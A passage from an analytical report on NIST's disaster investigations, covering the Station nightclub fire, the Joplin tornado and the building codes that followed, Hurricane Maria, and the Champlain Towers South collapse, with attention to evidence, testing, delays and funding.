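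NIST therefore had to rely on what others would share. WPRI gave it the full tape, and the *Providence Journal* passed on information from its interviews with survivors. In November 2003 NIST appealed to the public for photographs, recollections and samples, and opened an anonymous phone line. The Attorney General's staff let investigators watch an amateur video and listen to recordings of emergency calls and fire department radio, but only at a state office. The recordings had no common clock, so the team matched them using events that appeared in more than one, such as the arrival of the first fire engine.

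NIST bought similar foam, with and without fire retardant, to stand in for the club's. It aimed a firework like the band's at each from four feet away. The untreated foam caught fire in about ten seconds, much as the club's foam does on the tape. The treated foam did not catch fire, even when the team cut a ledge in it to trap sparks, and neither did bare wood panelling. This is good evidence that the foam on the club's walls was untreated. Firehouse's *Accounts Differ Over Foam at R.I. Club* reported that detectives had reached the same view, and quoted the supplier's president as saying that the club had bought the "cheapest" material.

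Under the same heat, however, ATF's samples from the basement caught fire slightly sooner than NIST's untreated substitute foam and released little more than a third as much heat at their peak. Grosshandler and colleagues could not explain the difference, though they suggested that chemistry, storage or water from fire hoses might have played a part. They argued that it mattered little because the foam mainly served to ignite the wood, which accounted for more than 95 per cent of the fuel. That argument is strong for the later stages of the fire but weaker for the first 90 seconds, when the foam was spreading the fire and most people still had a chance of getting out, and the tape is better evidence for that period than any test on substitute foam.

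NIST had hoped to check its model of the fire against the cause of each death, but the medical reports were missing and the tape did not provide that information. NIST had only a diagram of where rescuers found the 96 people who died at the scene, so it could not say how many died from heat, from poisonous gas or in the crush at the door.

NIST might have got more evidence by waiting. The criminal case ended in 2006 without a trial, after the band's tour manager pleaded guilty and the club's two owners pleaded no contest. Claims Journal (2006) reported that the Attorney General asked a judge that November to open the foam tests and expert statements to the public. NIST had published its report 17 months earlier. Waiting would probably have improved its account of the foam and the deaths, but it would have delayed recommendations based mainly on evidence already on film.

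### The burn with and without sprinklers

The Station had no sprinklers, and the 2003 model codes did not require them in an existing club of its kind. To find out what difference sprinklers would have made, Grosshandler and colleagues rebuilt about a fifth of the club in a NIST laboratory. The room was 35 feet by 23 feet, with a stage, a drummer's alcove, carpet, and untreated foam glued over wood panelling. They lit the foam at both front corners of the alcove, first in a room without sprinklers and then in one with five.

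Without sprinklers, the temperature at the ceiling above the stage passed 800 °C in about 50 seconds. With sprinklers, it peaked at 380 °C after about 20 seconds and was back to about 20 °C within 40 seconds of ignition. The first sprinkler opened at 23 seconds, two more had opened by 27 seconds, and the other two did not open. The table gives conditions about four and a half feet above the floor, roughly head height.

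| | Danger level | Time to reach it without sprinklers | Worst reading with sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | above 120 °C | 71–76 seconds | under 28 °C |
| Heat striking a surface | above 2.5 kW per sq m | 61 seconds | under 0.32 kW per sq m |
| Hydrogen cyanide | above 0.02% | 71–75 seconds | under 0.004% |
| Carbon monoxide | above 0.5% | 82–92 seconds | under 0.04% |
| Oxygen | below 12% | 85–87 seconds | above 20.6% |

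The two laboratory burns used the same room, foam and method of ignition, and they began alike. At 25 seconds, the ceiling in both had reached about 175 °C at one point over the dance floor and about 125 °C at another. The temperatures diverged only after the water started, so the water is by far the best explanation for the difference. Comparing The Station with a real fire in a club that had sprinklers would have been much less informative, because the clubs would also have differed in their walls, exits and crowds.

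This design also makes the missing foam less of a problem. If the club's foam burned differently from NIST's, the times in the table may be wrong for the club, but the comparison between the two burns is still fair because both used the same foam. The basement foam released less heat in ATF's tests, so it would probably not have been harder for sprinklers to control.

NIST ran each burn only once, so the experiment cannot show how often sprinklers would succeed. The sprinklers that sprayed water were also a quick-response type. In the burn without water, NIST installed ordinary sprinklers only to time their opening, and the first opened at 33 seconds. Ordinary sprinklers in a club would have had to control a larger fire than the quick-response ones did, and NIST did not test whether they could.

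### Modelling the fire and the evacuation

NIST then simulated the whole club with the Fire Dynamics Simulator, the program it also used for the World Trade Center. The team settled on grid cells about four inches wide, since the simulated fire grew too slowly with cells twice that width and too fast with cells half that width. They also adjusted other inputs, such as how fast the foam could burn, until the simulation roughly reproduced the laboratory fire. The match with that fire is therefore not independent support for the model.

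The WPRI tape was a better test, although the team had also used it to set the times at which doors and windows opened. The simulated smoke and flames broadly matched the tape. In the simulation, much of the club was too hot within 100 seconds for anyone standing to survive, but air near the floor stayed cooler by the front door and the open windows of the bar. This fits the evidence that people were still escaping through those windows four minutes into the fire, and that rescuers found few bodies in the bar. When the team added sprinklers to the same model, the simulated fire was out after 114 seconds.

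The team modelled the evacuation with two commercial programs that move simulated people towards exits. It put 420 people in the club and assumed that everyone reacted at once and went to the nearest exit. Even with no fire and every exit open, the club took between 188 and 202 seconds to empty, and at 90 seconds between 166 and 208 people were still inside. When the team simulated the stage door closing after 30 seconds and the front entrance jamming after 90, as happened in the real fire, 271 people were still inside at 90 seconds.

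Doubling the width of the single inner door only made up for the loss of the stage door. So a club with exits that met the 2003 codes could not have emptied in the time this fire allowed. A real evacuation would have gone worse, since the programs did not model smoke or the time people take to work out what is happening. Wider exits would have helped, but many people would still have needed something to slow the fire.

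### The codes that changed before the report

In July 2003, five months after the fire and nearly two years before NIST's report, the National Fire Protection Association approved a set of "tentative interim amendments", which are emergency changes made between editions of a code. They changed the association's Life Safety Code and, in some cases, its separate building code. The International Code Council considered its own changes at a hearing that September.

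| | Change before the report | NIST's recommendation, June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | Fire Protection Association, July 2003: in all new nightclubs, and in existing ones for more than 100 people | The same |
| Crowd managers | Fire Protection Association, July 2003: trained managers at new and existing venues, not just those for 1,000 people or more | Research into what crowd managers achieve; staff training in clubs that take over 90 seconds to empty |
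| Exits | Fire Protection Association, July 2003: owners must inspect exits and keep records; a standing crowd of more than 250 requires a safety evaluation | A main entrance for two-thirds of capacity; enough exits even if one is unusable |
| Interior finish | Code Council, after September 2003 hearing: foam with a textile or vinyl facing must pass a flame-spread test | No untreated foam as a finish in any nightclub; clear identification, perhaps by colouring it red or orange |

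The laboratory burns probably did not influence the sprinkler amendment. When NIST (2003) described its progress on 17 July, it listed a preliminary computer model but no burns, which it first reported in November. Grosshandler and colleagues acknowledged that their sprinkler recommendation matched what the Association had already done. On this point, the investigation checked a decision made in a hurry. The results could have counted against the amendment, for instance if the foam had burned too fast for sprinklers to control.

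NIST had more to add on exits. The International Code Council had rejected proposals at its September 2003 hearing for main entrances that could take 67 or 75 per cent of a crowd, mainly because the proposals lacked technical justification. NIST's evacuation models provided some, but they were published 21 months after the hearing. NIST still thought that parts of its advice on exits needed more research before anyone could submit a formal proposal. Its recommended ban on untreated foam also still needed a formal proposal.

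### Uneven adoption and exemptions

The July amendments did not apply in states that based their law on the International Code Council's codes. Rhode Island adopted the Association's codes with the amendments the same year. It also ended the "grandfather clause" that had exempted older buildings from newer fire rules, and gave existing clubs until July 2005 or July 2006, depending on size, to install sprinklers.

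But Rhode Island's sprinkler rule started at 150 people instead of 100, and it exempted places of worship and some government buildings. The Association's amendment exempted existing clubs for 100 people or fewer. Neither threshold would have exempted The Station. The case for a threshold is that sprinklers are expensive for a small bar, and Grosshandler and colleagues accepted that code bodies and local governments would weigh safety against cost. They still recommended 100, but they had not calculated the costs and benefits of that figure, and they called for research into tools for doing so. Legislators therefore had good evidence that sprinklers work but little help in deciding how large a club should be before it needs them.

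Arguably, the codes were not the main problem. State law already barred flammable acoustic foam from the walls of places like bars, according to Firehouse's *Investigators Inspect Club Soundproofing*. Fire inspectors had visited The Station in November 2001 and November 2002, but NIST found no mention of the foam in town or state records from before the fire. NIST did not examine the code in force in West Warwick because it aimed to improve model codes, so it could not say how far better enforcement alone would have prevented the deaths.

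NIST's first recommendation was that states and cities adopt a model code, enforce it aggressively and employ enough qualified inspectors. It also argued that a code should still protect people when an owner breaks part of it. An annual inspection can easily miss foam that someone installs the following week, but sprinklers would still be there during a fire.

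## The Joplin tornado and the building standard that followed

On Sunday, 22 May 2011, a tornado crossed Joplin, a city of about 50,000 people in Missouri. Its path through the built-up area was six miles long and up to a mile wide. It killed 161 people, injured more than 1,000 and wrecked more than 8,000 buildings. According to NIST's *The Joplin Tornado*, no single tornado had killed as many Americans since official records began in 1950. The National Weather Service had warned the city 17 minutes before the tornado touched down, longer than average, and Joplin had kept up with the latest building codes.

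### Why NIST treated a storm as a building failure

The 2002 Act applies to buildings, not weather, and many of the people who died in Joplin were indoors. The city had carefully followed its building codes, but they did not cover tornadoes. In its draft report, NIST found tornado standards for nuclear power plants, safe rooms and storm shelters, but "no standards for the tornado-resistant design of ordinary buildings", as quoted in Building Design + Construction.

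Engineers already designed buildings for hurricanes by looking up a wind speed on a national map and calculating the pressure on walls and roof. They had no such map or method for tornadoes. Long Phan, a NIST engineer on the Joplin team, said the profession had regarded a tornado as "an act of God", too severe, random and expensive to design for, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees. NIST therefore had to find out whether that belief was true, as well as why particular buildings fell.

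### Wind, buildings and warnings

Four NIST researchers reached Missouri within two days. Marc Levitan, a wind engineer, led the investigation. Nobody had measured the wind, because the nearest radar was 60 miles away. The Weather Service estimates a tornado's wind speed from the damage it causes, using the Enhanced Fujita (EF) Scale, which runs from EF0 (65 to 85 mph) to EF5 (over 200 mph). The scale lists 28 kinds of building and tree, but only five are sturdy enough for damage to them to indicate EF5 winds.

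NIST's team rated 25 buildings this way and studied their design documents. But it is circular to estimate the wind from a building's damage and then use that estimate to judge how well the building withstood the wind. Frank Lombardo, another NIST engineer, checked the wind estimates using the tens of thousands of trees the tornado had knocked down. He simulated tornadoes of different strengths passing through the trees until the simulated pattern of fallen trees matched aerial photographs.

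The most useful finding was that extreme winds had covered only a small area. The Joplin tornado was rated EF5, but winds across more than 70 per cent of the area it swept did not exceed 135 mph, the top of the EF2 range and a speed engineers can design for.

The team also matched deaths to buildings and to the way each building failed. At St John's, one of the area's two hospitals, the concrete and steel frames held but the windows shattered. Debris flew through the halls where patients and staff were huddling, and more than a dozen people died. At a Home Depot store, wall panels fell inward and killed eight people (Rhee, de Toledo and Levitan, 2024, *Progress on Implementation of Recommendations from Joplin Tornado NCST Investigation*). Stronger windows would not have protected the people in the store. Joplin had no public shelters, and NIST found little evidence that the marked refuge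 areas in commercial buildings had held up better than the rooms around them.

Erica Kuligowski, a sociologist and fire engineer, and her colleagues interviewed 140 survivors to learn why so many had not taken cover. The city sounded its sirens every week as a test, and about three-quarters of tornado warnings nationally are false alarms. The sirens had already sounded once that afternoon for a different storm north of Joplin, so some people thought the second sounding was an all-clear. Others looked outside to check, but heavy rain hid the tornado. Kuligowski found many of the survivors by walking through damaged neighbourhoods and relief tents, so the interviews are better evidence of how the warnings failed than of how often each failure happened.

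The final report came out in March 2014, nearly three years after the tornado. The draft by Kuligowski, Lombardo and colleagues (2013) listed 47 findings and 16 recommendations, of which four concerned measuring tornadoes, eight concerned buildings and shelters, and four concerned warnings.

### Twelve years from disaster to law

Recommendation 5 called for national standards for tornado-resistant design and their adoption in model codes and local law. Levitan called this a "long and arduous process" in Insurance Journal's *Final Report on Joplin Tornado Highlights Communication, Building Standards* (2014). The new requirements had to go into ASCE 7 first, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for the loads a building must withstand, because the International Building Code takes its wind loads from it.

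| Date | Step | Time since the tornado |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | NIST publishes its final report; work on a tornado chapter for ASCE 7 begins that year | 2 years 10 months |
| 2015 | NIST and ASCE hold a first workshop on tornado hazard maps | about 4 years |
| 2019 | They hold a second workshop on the maps | about 8 years |
| December 2021 | ASCE publishes the 2022 edition, ASCE 7-22, with maps and a tornado chapter | 10 years 6 months |
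| 2022 | ASCE, NIST and FEMA staff propose the new loads for the International Building Code | about 11 years |
| 2023 | The International Code Council publishes the 2024 edition, the first with tornado loads | about 12 years |
| End of 2023 | Florida's 2023 building code takes effect | 12 years 7 months |

In September 2024, Rhee and colleagues listed only one state code, Florida's, among the results of the Joplin work, along with Houston's city code. Both places are on the hurricane coast, where builders are used to designing for wind. Adoption has taken longer elsewhere. ASCE (2022) reported that most communities would probably not have the new standard in law until about 2025, 14 years after the tornado.

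Most of the delay came before any code committee voted, because NIST first had to map tornado wind speeds. NIST started with more than 60 years of Weather Service records, but these left out many tornadoes that had crossed open country without hitting anything. NIST and an engineering firm, Applied Research Associates, used statistical methods to fill the gaps. They also had to account for building size, since a tornado is more likely to hit a large hospital than a single house. For a school, the map gives a wind speed with about a 3 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or roughly 1 in 1,600 each year.

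To convert tornado wind speeds into loads on a building, researchers needed to know how a tornado pushes and lifts the structure. They studied radar records of low-level winds and passed small whirlwinds over model buildings in a wind tunnel.

Joplin's lessons reached the codes much sooner where the engineering already existed. The Code Council had published a standard for tornado shelters in 2008, so a proposal only had to specify which buildings needed a shelter. In late 2015, less than two years after NIST's report, the Council agreed to require shelters in new school buildings and additions to existing campuses in the most tornado-prone regions. FMLink's *First codes adopted based on NIST Joplin tornado study* (2015) described these as the first code changes from the investigation. The nightclub amendments of 2003 took only five months, but they also relied on equipment that was already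 on the market.

### The investigators who stayed

The tornado chapter might well never have been adopted if NIST's team had disbanded in 2014. Levitan chaired the ASCE committee that drafted it, according to the construction magazine ENR. He and Pataya Scott of FEMA then wrote one of the two proposals to add it to the International Building Code, the International Code Council reported. A committee revising the code unanimously adopted the new loads. Proposals on exits after the nightclub fire had failed because they lacked technical justification, but the people making the tornado proposal had spent years producing that justification.

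NIST staff also tried to persuade the states and cities that would have to adopt the code. They searched storm records for tornado strikes on important buildings and by October 2023 had counted more than 850 on schools and 200 on fire and ambulance stations. With FEMA, they wrote a design guide for engineers and an economic analysis of the new requirements.

This close involvement makes NIST a less independent judge of the new standard, but so far its staff have been willing to look for faults in it. Rhee and colleagues reported that some of the load calculations, carried over from those for ordinary wind, probably do not represent a small tornado hitting a large building. NIST has paid for research to correct them in the 2028 edition, which should also have new maps.

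### The recommendations that stalled

In 2014, NIST described all 16 recommendations as "achievable within a reasonable period of time" in its *Joplin Tornado Investigation Recommendations*. Ten years later, Rhee and colleagues still listed much unfinished work. NIST had yet to complete guidance on public sheltering and had to revise and resubmit one proposal for the International Building Code. The planned standard for estimating tornado wind speeds, which would improve the EF Scale and add methods such as Lombardo's, was passing through committee one chapter at a time. The committee was still voting on it in 2025, according to NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Act Annual Report Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*.

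The first recommendation was to measure the wind inside tornadoes directly. In the 2025 fiscal year, NIST began developing a sensor that a drone could carry into a tornado, and tested a prototype in a wind tunnel. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Weather Service's parent agency, leads the work on that recommendation. NIST could draft a chapter of a standard with its own staff and contractors, but could not install a national network of instruments. Levitan was due to give the advisory committee another progress report in September 2026, according to the agenda for NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee (NCSTAC) Meeting* (2026).

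### Cost, and the buildings left out

Making every building resist the worst tornadoes would be "economically prohibitive", said James LaDue, a Weather Service meteorologist who worked with NIST on the wind-speed standard, and shelters exist for that reason. Cost was also the old objection to designing for tornadoes at all, but NIST replies that most are much weaker. By its figures, in a briefing published by the International Code Council (2023), 97 per cent of American tornadoes from 1995 to 2016 were EF2 or below.

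That answers the claim that design is futile, but it does not establish how much the new loads add to the price of a school. NIST's economic analysis covered the effect on commercial and institutional building, but NIST commissioned it to support adoption of its own recommendation, so a sceptical city council might reasonably want a second estimate.

To keep the cost down, the standard covers only buildings, such as schools, hospitals and fire stations, whose failure would endanger many people or cut off an essential service. Ordinary houses are exempt, although more than 7,400 of the buildings damaged in Joplin were homes, and the tornado completely destroyed about 40 per cent of those.

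Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a tornado is unlikely to hit any one house, and that a shelter protects a family for less money than a stronger house would. This is convincing for a single house but less so for a whole city, because a tornado that crosses a city will hit many houses. NIST and FEMA have written a fact sheet for builders of one- and two-family houses, and NIST plans guidance for other exempt buildings, but both are voluntary.

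Leaving out large warehouses is harder to defend. In December 2021, the month ASCE published the new standard, a tornado killed six people at an Amazon warehouse in Edwardsville, Illinois. NIST staff inspected three more damaged warehouses after tornadoes in the spring of 2024, and none had a storm shelter. One, in Portage, Michigan, was built in 2020, and the wind there reached only about 105 mph. NIST has told Illinois officials that they could require shelters, put warehouses in a stricter category or set a minimum design wind speed.

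### Hurricane Maria

NIST's next storm investigation has taken far longer. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left some neighbourhoods without power for almost a year. An estimated 2,975 people died in the aftermath (Coto, 2026, *Federal audit finds Puerto Rico awaiting billions of dollars nearly a decade*). NIST set up a team in February 2018.

The team's main preliminary finding is that the most dangerous conditions came in the days and weeks after the storm (International Code Council, *NIST Releases Preliminary Findings on Hurricane Maria*, 2025). Damage surveys alone would probably have missed many causes of death, so the investigators studied how five hospitals and five shelters functioned, surveyed more than 1,500 households and interviewed 410 relatives of people who died. They also tested models of Puerto Rico's mountains in a wind tunnel, because slopes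 can speed up the wind.

This work would have been slow anyway, and the pandemic then forced the team to move several surveys online. After Hurricane Fiona hit the island in 2022, NIST extended the study to cover it. In June 2023, the team expected to have draft reports by the autumn of 2024, according to NIST's *News and Updates*. By July 2025, NIST was promising drafts for public comment in 2026. In September 2026, eight years and seven months after the investigation began, the team's leaders were still scheduled to summarize their progress for the advisory committee. That is already about three times as long as the period between the Joplin tornado and the final report on it.

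Long investigations also tie up staff and money. NIST sent a small team to look at the Los Angeles wildfires in February 2025 but decided against a full investigation "due to resource constraints".

NIST expects its recommendations on Hurricane Maria to include standards that account for faster winds over hills, and backup power for hospital elevators and air-conditioning. Tornado loads took nine years and nine months to get from NIST's final report on Joplin into a state building code. At that pace, even if NIST published its final report on Maria at the end of 2026, the first binding rule would arrive in 2036, 19 years after the hurricane.

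## The Champlain Towers South collapse, 2021

At 1:22 a.m. on 24 June 2021, about half of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed and killed 98 people. The building had stood on the Atlantic coast since 1981. The trigger had been obvious in NIST's earlier cases, such as aircraft, fireworks or a tornado, but no storm or explosion had preceded this collapse, and nobody knew why the building had fallen.

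### Opening the investigation

NIST's first staff reached Surfside the next day. The agency sent six people to protect critical evidence and gather information for deciding whether to open a full investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021). Before ordering one, NIST's Director checks that the 2002 Act covers the event and that the building's materials and type of construction are common across a region or the country. The second condition suits an agency that wants to improve building codes, since lessons from a unique building would help few other people. Champlain Towers South had concrete floor slabs resting directly on columns, a common design for apartment blocks. The acting Director opened an investigation on 30 June.

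NIST uses a scoring tool to decide whether to make a first visit to a disaster site. The score is based on deaths and potential deaths, problems with evacuation or rescue, relevance to the United States, the team's safety and resources, and the chance of learning something that would change a code. In the 2025 fiscal year, NIST scored 14 events and visited the site of only one, the Los Angeles wildfires. Its reasons for not visiting the others included building practices abroad that differed from American ones, a lack of new lessons, and limited money and staff.

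### Rescuers, police and the court

Rescue crews were still searching the rubble when NIST arrived, and the Act forbids a team to impede them. In New York in 2001, most of the steel was gone before engineers could examine it. At Surfside, NIST and the Miami-Dade police wrote guidance for the rescuers on which pieces of the building to set aside. Workers recorded where each piece lay before they removed it, then marked and tagged it. By the end of July 2021, all the evidence was in secure storage. Investigators could later use the tags, the drawings and a computer model to work out where in the building a slab or column came from.

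The police held all of this evidence because their homicide bureau was investigating the deaths, but they gave NIST access. NIST was therefore in a much better position than after the Station nightclub fire, when it never obtained a sample of the club's foam.

The people suing over the collapse also wanted to examine the concrete. Michael Hanzman, the Florida judge handling their case, had promised that everyone could do "the investigations they need", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preserving evidence key to Florida collapse probe, judge says at hearing* (2021). Five months later, their experts were still seeking access to the warehouse.

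On 28 January 2022, NIST wrote to the police that it would keep "exclusive custody and control of the debris" and that nobody else could inspect or test it without NIST's consent. Hanzman learned of this from a county lawyer at a hearing the same day, according to the Miami Herald's *Feds try to block victims of Surfside condo collapse*. He had already issued a subpoena giving the litigants access. He said he was "somewhat shocked" that a federal agency would make them wait two or three years until it finished. The county argued that sharing the evidence would compromise the police investigation.

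The county's own lawyer was at first unsure who held the debris. After checking for half an hour, she told Judge Hanzman that NIST had custody but that the county had made no agreement to hand it over, according to The Real Deal's *Showdown in Surfside collapse saga involving federal agency could delay trial* (2022). Hanzman ordered the county to give the litigants access and to settle the terms with NIST and the court-appointed lawyer running the condominium association. A week later he said he would not tolerate delay "for a turf war over this evidence", according to the Miami Herald's *Parties in the Surfside condo collapse lawsuit could soon gain access*.

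Each side had a reasonable concern, because once one expert has cut up a slab, nobody else can test it whole. Measuring a slab does no harm. Judith Mitrani-Reiser, who led the investigation, and her colleague Jennifer Huergo reported to NIST's advisory committee that the litigants' experts examined the evidence and ran non-destructive tests in February and March 2022 (*NCST Investigation of the Champlain Towers South Collapse*, 2022). The lawsuit ended that June, so NIST and the litigants never had to argue over who could cut the slabs in the warehouse first.

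The judge approved a settlement of $1.02 billion, according to Engineering News-Record's *Florida Condo Collapse Probe to Begin Invasive Sample Testing*. The law firm Winston & Strawn thought his refusal to move the trial from March 2023 had probably helped bring about the settlement (Winston & Strawn's *$997 Million to Settle the Surfside Condo Collapse Class Action* (2022)). Miami New Times reported that the litigants' experts gave NIST hundreds of samples, which brought its collection to more than 600 pieces. NIST also received their test records.

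### Priority over civil suits

Congress amended the 2002 Act in August 2022, two months after the settlement. Until then, its rules on priority had not mentioned lawsuits, and Hanzman had complained in January that nobody had shown him a law giving NIST exclusive control. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *National Construction Safety Team Act*, also gives a team priority over "any civil suit or civil action". The team must cooperate with litigants where practicable, as long as this does not compromise its investigation or the preservation of evidence.

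The statute contains no explanation for the change, but its wording closely matches the Surfside dispute. If the same dispute arose today, NIST could cite the Act to the judge. The litigants could cite it too, since an inspection that involves no cutting would be hard to call impracticable.

But the Act does not define "priority". A court might have to decide whether it means only that NIST tests first, or that everyone else must wait until NIST has finished. NIST kept the Surfside evidence until November 2024, 20 months after the trial date. If the litigants had been unable to examine it until then, the trial would probably have been delayed, and the defendants would have had less reason to settle.

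### Waiting to cut the concrete

The dispute with the litigants seems to have delayed NIST by a few weeks at most. The agency lost much more time looking for somewhere to work.

In June 2022, NIST was preparing to drill out concrete cores and remove steel bars for testing, but its warehouse was too full. It needed a second building that was large, secure and accessible enough, and its legal priority over other investigators did not help it rent one. Miami New Times reported that Mitrani-Reiser blamed the delay partly on Miami's "challenging real estate market" and partly on the same slow purchasing that had held up the Hurricane Maria investigation. NIST's *May 31, 2023, Champlain Towers South Investigation Update* (2023) says that NIST and the police finished moving part of the evidence on 11 May 2023, nearly 23 months after the collapse.

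### What failed

NIST released its technical findings on 22 June 2026, almost five years after the collapse. NIST (2026) concluded that the failure most likely began three weeks before the tower fell, under the pool deck, a concrete slab beside the tower that also formed the garage roof. The slab broke around the tops of two garage columns, about two weeks apart. Engineers call this "punching shear" because the column appears to punch through the slab. The slab sagged by an inch or two but did not fall, because the surrounding columns took the extra load.

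| Time before the tower fell | What witnesses, photographs and records show |
|---|---|
| About 3 weeks | A long crack in a planter wall on the deck; a nearby gate jams, with one side up to half an inch lower |
| About 1 week | The gate jams again, now an inch out of line; water runs down all four sides of a garage column |
| Less than 24 hours | A gap between a planter and the deck |
| 9 hours | A drip from a crack in the garage ceiling, which later pours like a tap |
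| 9 minutes | The last car enters the garage; nobody sees any fallen slab |
| 6 minutes | The parking deck beside the pool has fallen in; the first emergency caller reports an earthquake |
| 4 to 5 minutes | The pool deck falls, bay by bay, towards the tower |

The collapse would have wrecked only a garage and a pool if it had not spread from the deck into the tower. As the deck broke away, it tore concrete and steel out of two joints at the foot of the tower, where columns carried the weight of 13 storeys. The joints held for several minutes and then gave way. The middle of the tower fell and pulled the east part sideways until its lower columns failed. The west part survived, partly because a concrete wall stopped the collapse from spreading.

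Most of the deck's weakness dated from its design and construction. An engineering firm working for NIST compared the original design with the codes of the time and found that parts of the deck had less than half the required strength. The builders then weakened it further. A slab needs steel near its upper surface where it passes over a column, because bending stretches the concrete there. The drawings called for three-quarters of an inch of concrete above this steel, but investigators generally measured about two inches. The bars near the columns were 20 to 40 per cent further apart than on the drawings. At one column, only two bars passed over the top in each direction instead of four.

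The deck also carried more weight than its designer planned for. It had large planters that did not appear on the drawings, and repairs in 1996 and 1997 added sand and new paving.

The design, construction and added loads left the deck close to failing, but it had held up that weight for more than 20 years. Salty water had leaked into the concrete for decades and rusted the steel, and NIST attributes the timing of the 2021 failure to this corrosion.

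Corrosion is the least certain part of the explanation. The team recovered few bars from the most critical connections, and the amount of rust varied even along a single bar. The evidence is therefore indirect. The team found moderate to heavy rust on nearby bars, laboratory tests showed that moderate rust can significantly weaken a connection, and the team found no sudden event that could have set off the failure. That is enough for a "likely" cause, which is all the Act requires, but it does not establish how badly the steel had rusted at the two columns that failed first.

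### Ranking the explanations

The team began with about two dozen hypotheses and looked for evidence for and against each. It had hoped for better evidence, but NIST never found drawings of the building as completed. About 24 security cameras had been recording to a machine inside the building, and searchers recovered 25 hard drives from the rubble, but all were too damaged to read.

Video from another camera, facing the south side, helped to show where the tower had failed. In the first frame that shows the collapse, a section of the front wall has dropped about one storey without changing shape. The columns underneath must therefore have failed below the third floor, which counts against any explanation in which the collapse began near the roof.

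NIST next looked for where the deck had failed. Structural analysis identified six connections weak enough to have failed first. NIST ranked two of them as the most likely because one was close to the cracked planter and jammed gate, and witnesses had seen water running down the column at the other.

These calculations depended on how much load a connection could carry, so a university laboratory built eight full-size copies and loaded them until they broke. Each had a slab ten and a half feet square, made with stone believed to come from the original source. The researchers used salt water and electrodes to rust the steel in some copies.

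They also built two copies of the joints at the foot of the tower, applied a load of 650,000 pounds, and broke away the part that represented the deck. The joint lost its strength and the column began to drop. If the column had stayed up, the test would have counted against NIST's explanation that the falling pool deck brought down the tower.

NIST's team concluded that vibrations from the construction of 87 Park, an 18-storey block next door finished in 2019, were strong enough to feel but too weak at Champlain Towers' critical columns to do damage. Some people had blamed 87 Park for the collapse. Its builders had driven steel sheets into the ground about nine feet from the Champlain Towers garage wall, and people in the building had felt the shaking. The team obtained vibration records from the time, tested the ground and modelled how the vibrations would have travelled. It also ruled out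 sinkholes, hurricanes, explosions and the weight of roof repairs as significant causes.

NIST does not claim to know the exact order in which the remaining connections failed. Several sequences fit the evidence, but all of them begin at the same two columns and end with the deck tearing away from the tower.

### Acting before the answer

Others moved much faster than NIST. A Miami-Dade grand jury made recommendations on condominium safety in December 2021. According to BTW Media, Florida created statewide inspections for ageing condominiums in 2022 and required their owners to save for structural repairs, though it later revised the rules. At that point, NIST still lacked room to drill its cores. Elshahawy (2026) noted in *Surfside condo collapse began 3 weeks before tragedy* that many engineers had suspected the pool deck long before NIST confirmed it.

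Florida's legislators had assumed that poor maintenance was at least part of the problem, and NIST's finding on corrosion supports that. But most of the weakness came from the original design and construction. An inspector can see cracks, leaks and rust, but to discover that a slab has half the strength it needs, somebody has to check the drawings against the code and scan the concrete to locate the steel. The slower investigation therefore revealed a problem that Florida's law might not catch.

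NIST has not yet made recommendations. They will appear in its final report, along with the tests and computer models behind the findings, according to NIST (2026). NIST had not published that report by early December 2026. The draft was originally due in 2025, but NIST moved it to 2026. The Act's 90-day limit has not started because NIST says its work is not done.

In June 2025, NIST published a preliminary version of its check on the original design, which showed how weak the deck had been. Owners of similar buildings therefore did not have to wait for all of the findings.

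### Staff, money and time

NIST's NCST Advisory Committee attributes the long timeline to the pandemic, the extent of the destruction, the volume of evidence, and the difficulty of the tests and analysis. In its *NIST NCSTAC 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the committee acknowledged that members of the public were frustrated by the delay and by NIST's failure to assign responsibility. It asked the team to explain in its final report that the Act rules out assigning responsibility. It also wanted the team to discuss why people might have missed the warning signs, and how owners and engineers could recognise them elsewhere.

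In its first report, for 2003, the committee asked for a permanent investigations office with its own staff and $2 million in initial funding, according to NIST's *NCST Advisory Committee Submits First Annual Report to Congress*. It also asked for a $2 million reserve that the Director could spend when a disaster happened, and for investigators ready to leave immediately.

NIST now has a programme for studying disasters, but it still draws much of each team from people who have other work. Mitrani-Reiser and Huergo listed more than a dozen parts of the agency that contributed to the Surfside investigation, from earthquake engineers to statisticians. After advice from the committee in 2024, NIST began monitoring the investigators to keep them from taking on too much.

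The funding has also been temporary. The investigation spent about $5.76 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NIST. This money came from a one-off $40 million appropriation that also had to pay for hurricane work and research into building standards. That year's spending was more than a third of what Congress provided for the whole World Trade Center investigation, before adjusting for inflation. NIST's annual report doesn't include a total cost for Surfside. At the 2025 rate, the $2 million reserve the committee once requested would have lasted about four months.

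NIST has awarded more than 35 contracts and work orders for the investigation under ordinary federal purchasing rules. A standing budget, with warehouse space and laboratories already under contract, would probably have let the team cut its first samples somewhat sooner, but it would have done less to shorten the analysis that followed.

The shortage also affects disasters that NIST does not investigate, such as the Los Angeles fires. The advisory committee hoped that NIST would at least get funding to share what it had learned on its first visit there. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, NIST also made a preliminary visit but decided against a full investigation.

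NIST's main defence of the delay is that a wrong or incomplete answer would be worse. Mitrani-Reiser said the team wanted "as sound an understanding of the collapse as is technically feasible", and her co-lead, Glenn Bell, said it was "leaving no stone unturned". In its annual report, NIST argued that the findings would have far-reaching effects and so had to be of the highest quality. The advisory committee called the work thorough and the team's progress appropriate. It also predicted that the final report would be "unimpeachable", though the team had not finished writing it.

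This defence is convincing for the technical work. A quicker inquiry could have blamed the pool deck, as many engineers already did, without establishing how its collapse spread to the tower or whether the construction next door had played a part. But thoroughness does not explain the months NIST spent looking for a warehouse. Thoroughness is also a weaker reason for withholding every recommendation until the full report is ready, because NIST is already confident enough in its main findings to publish them.

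## Grenfell Tower and the research body that investigated earlier fires

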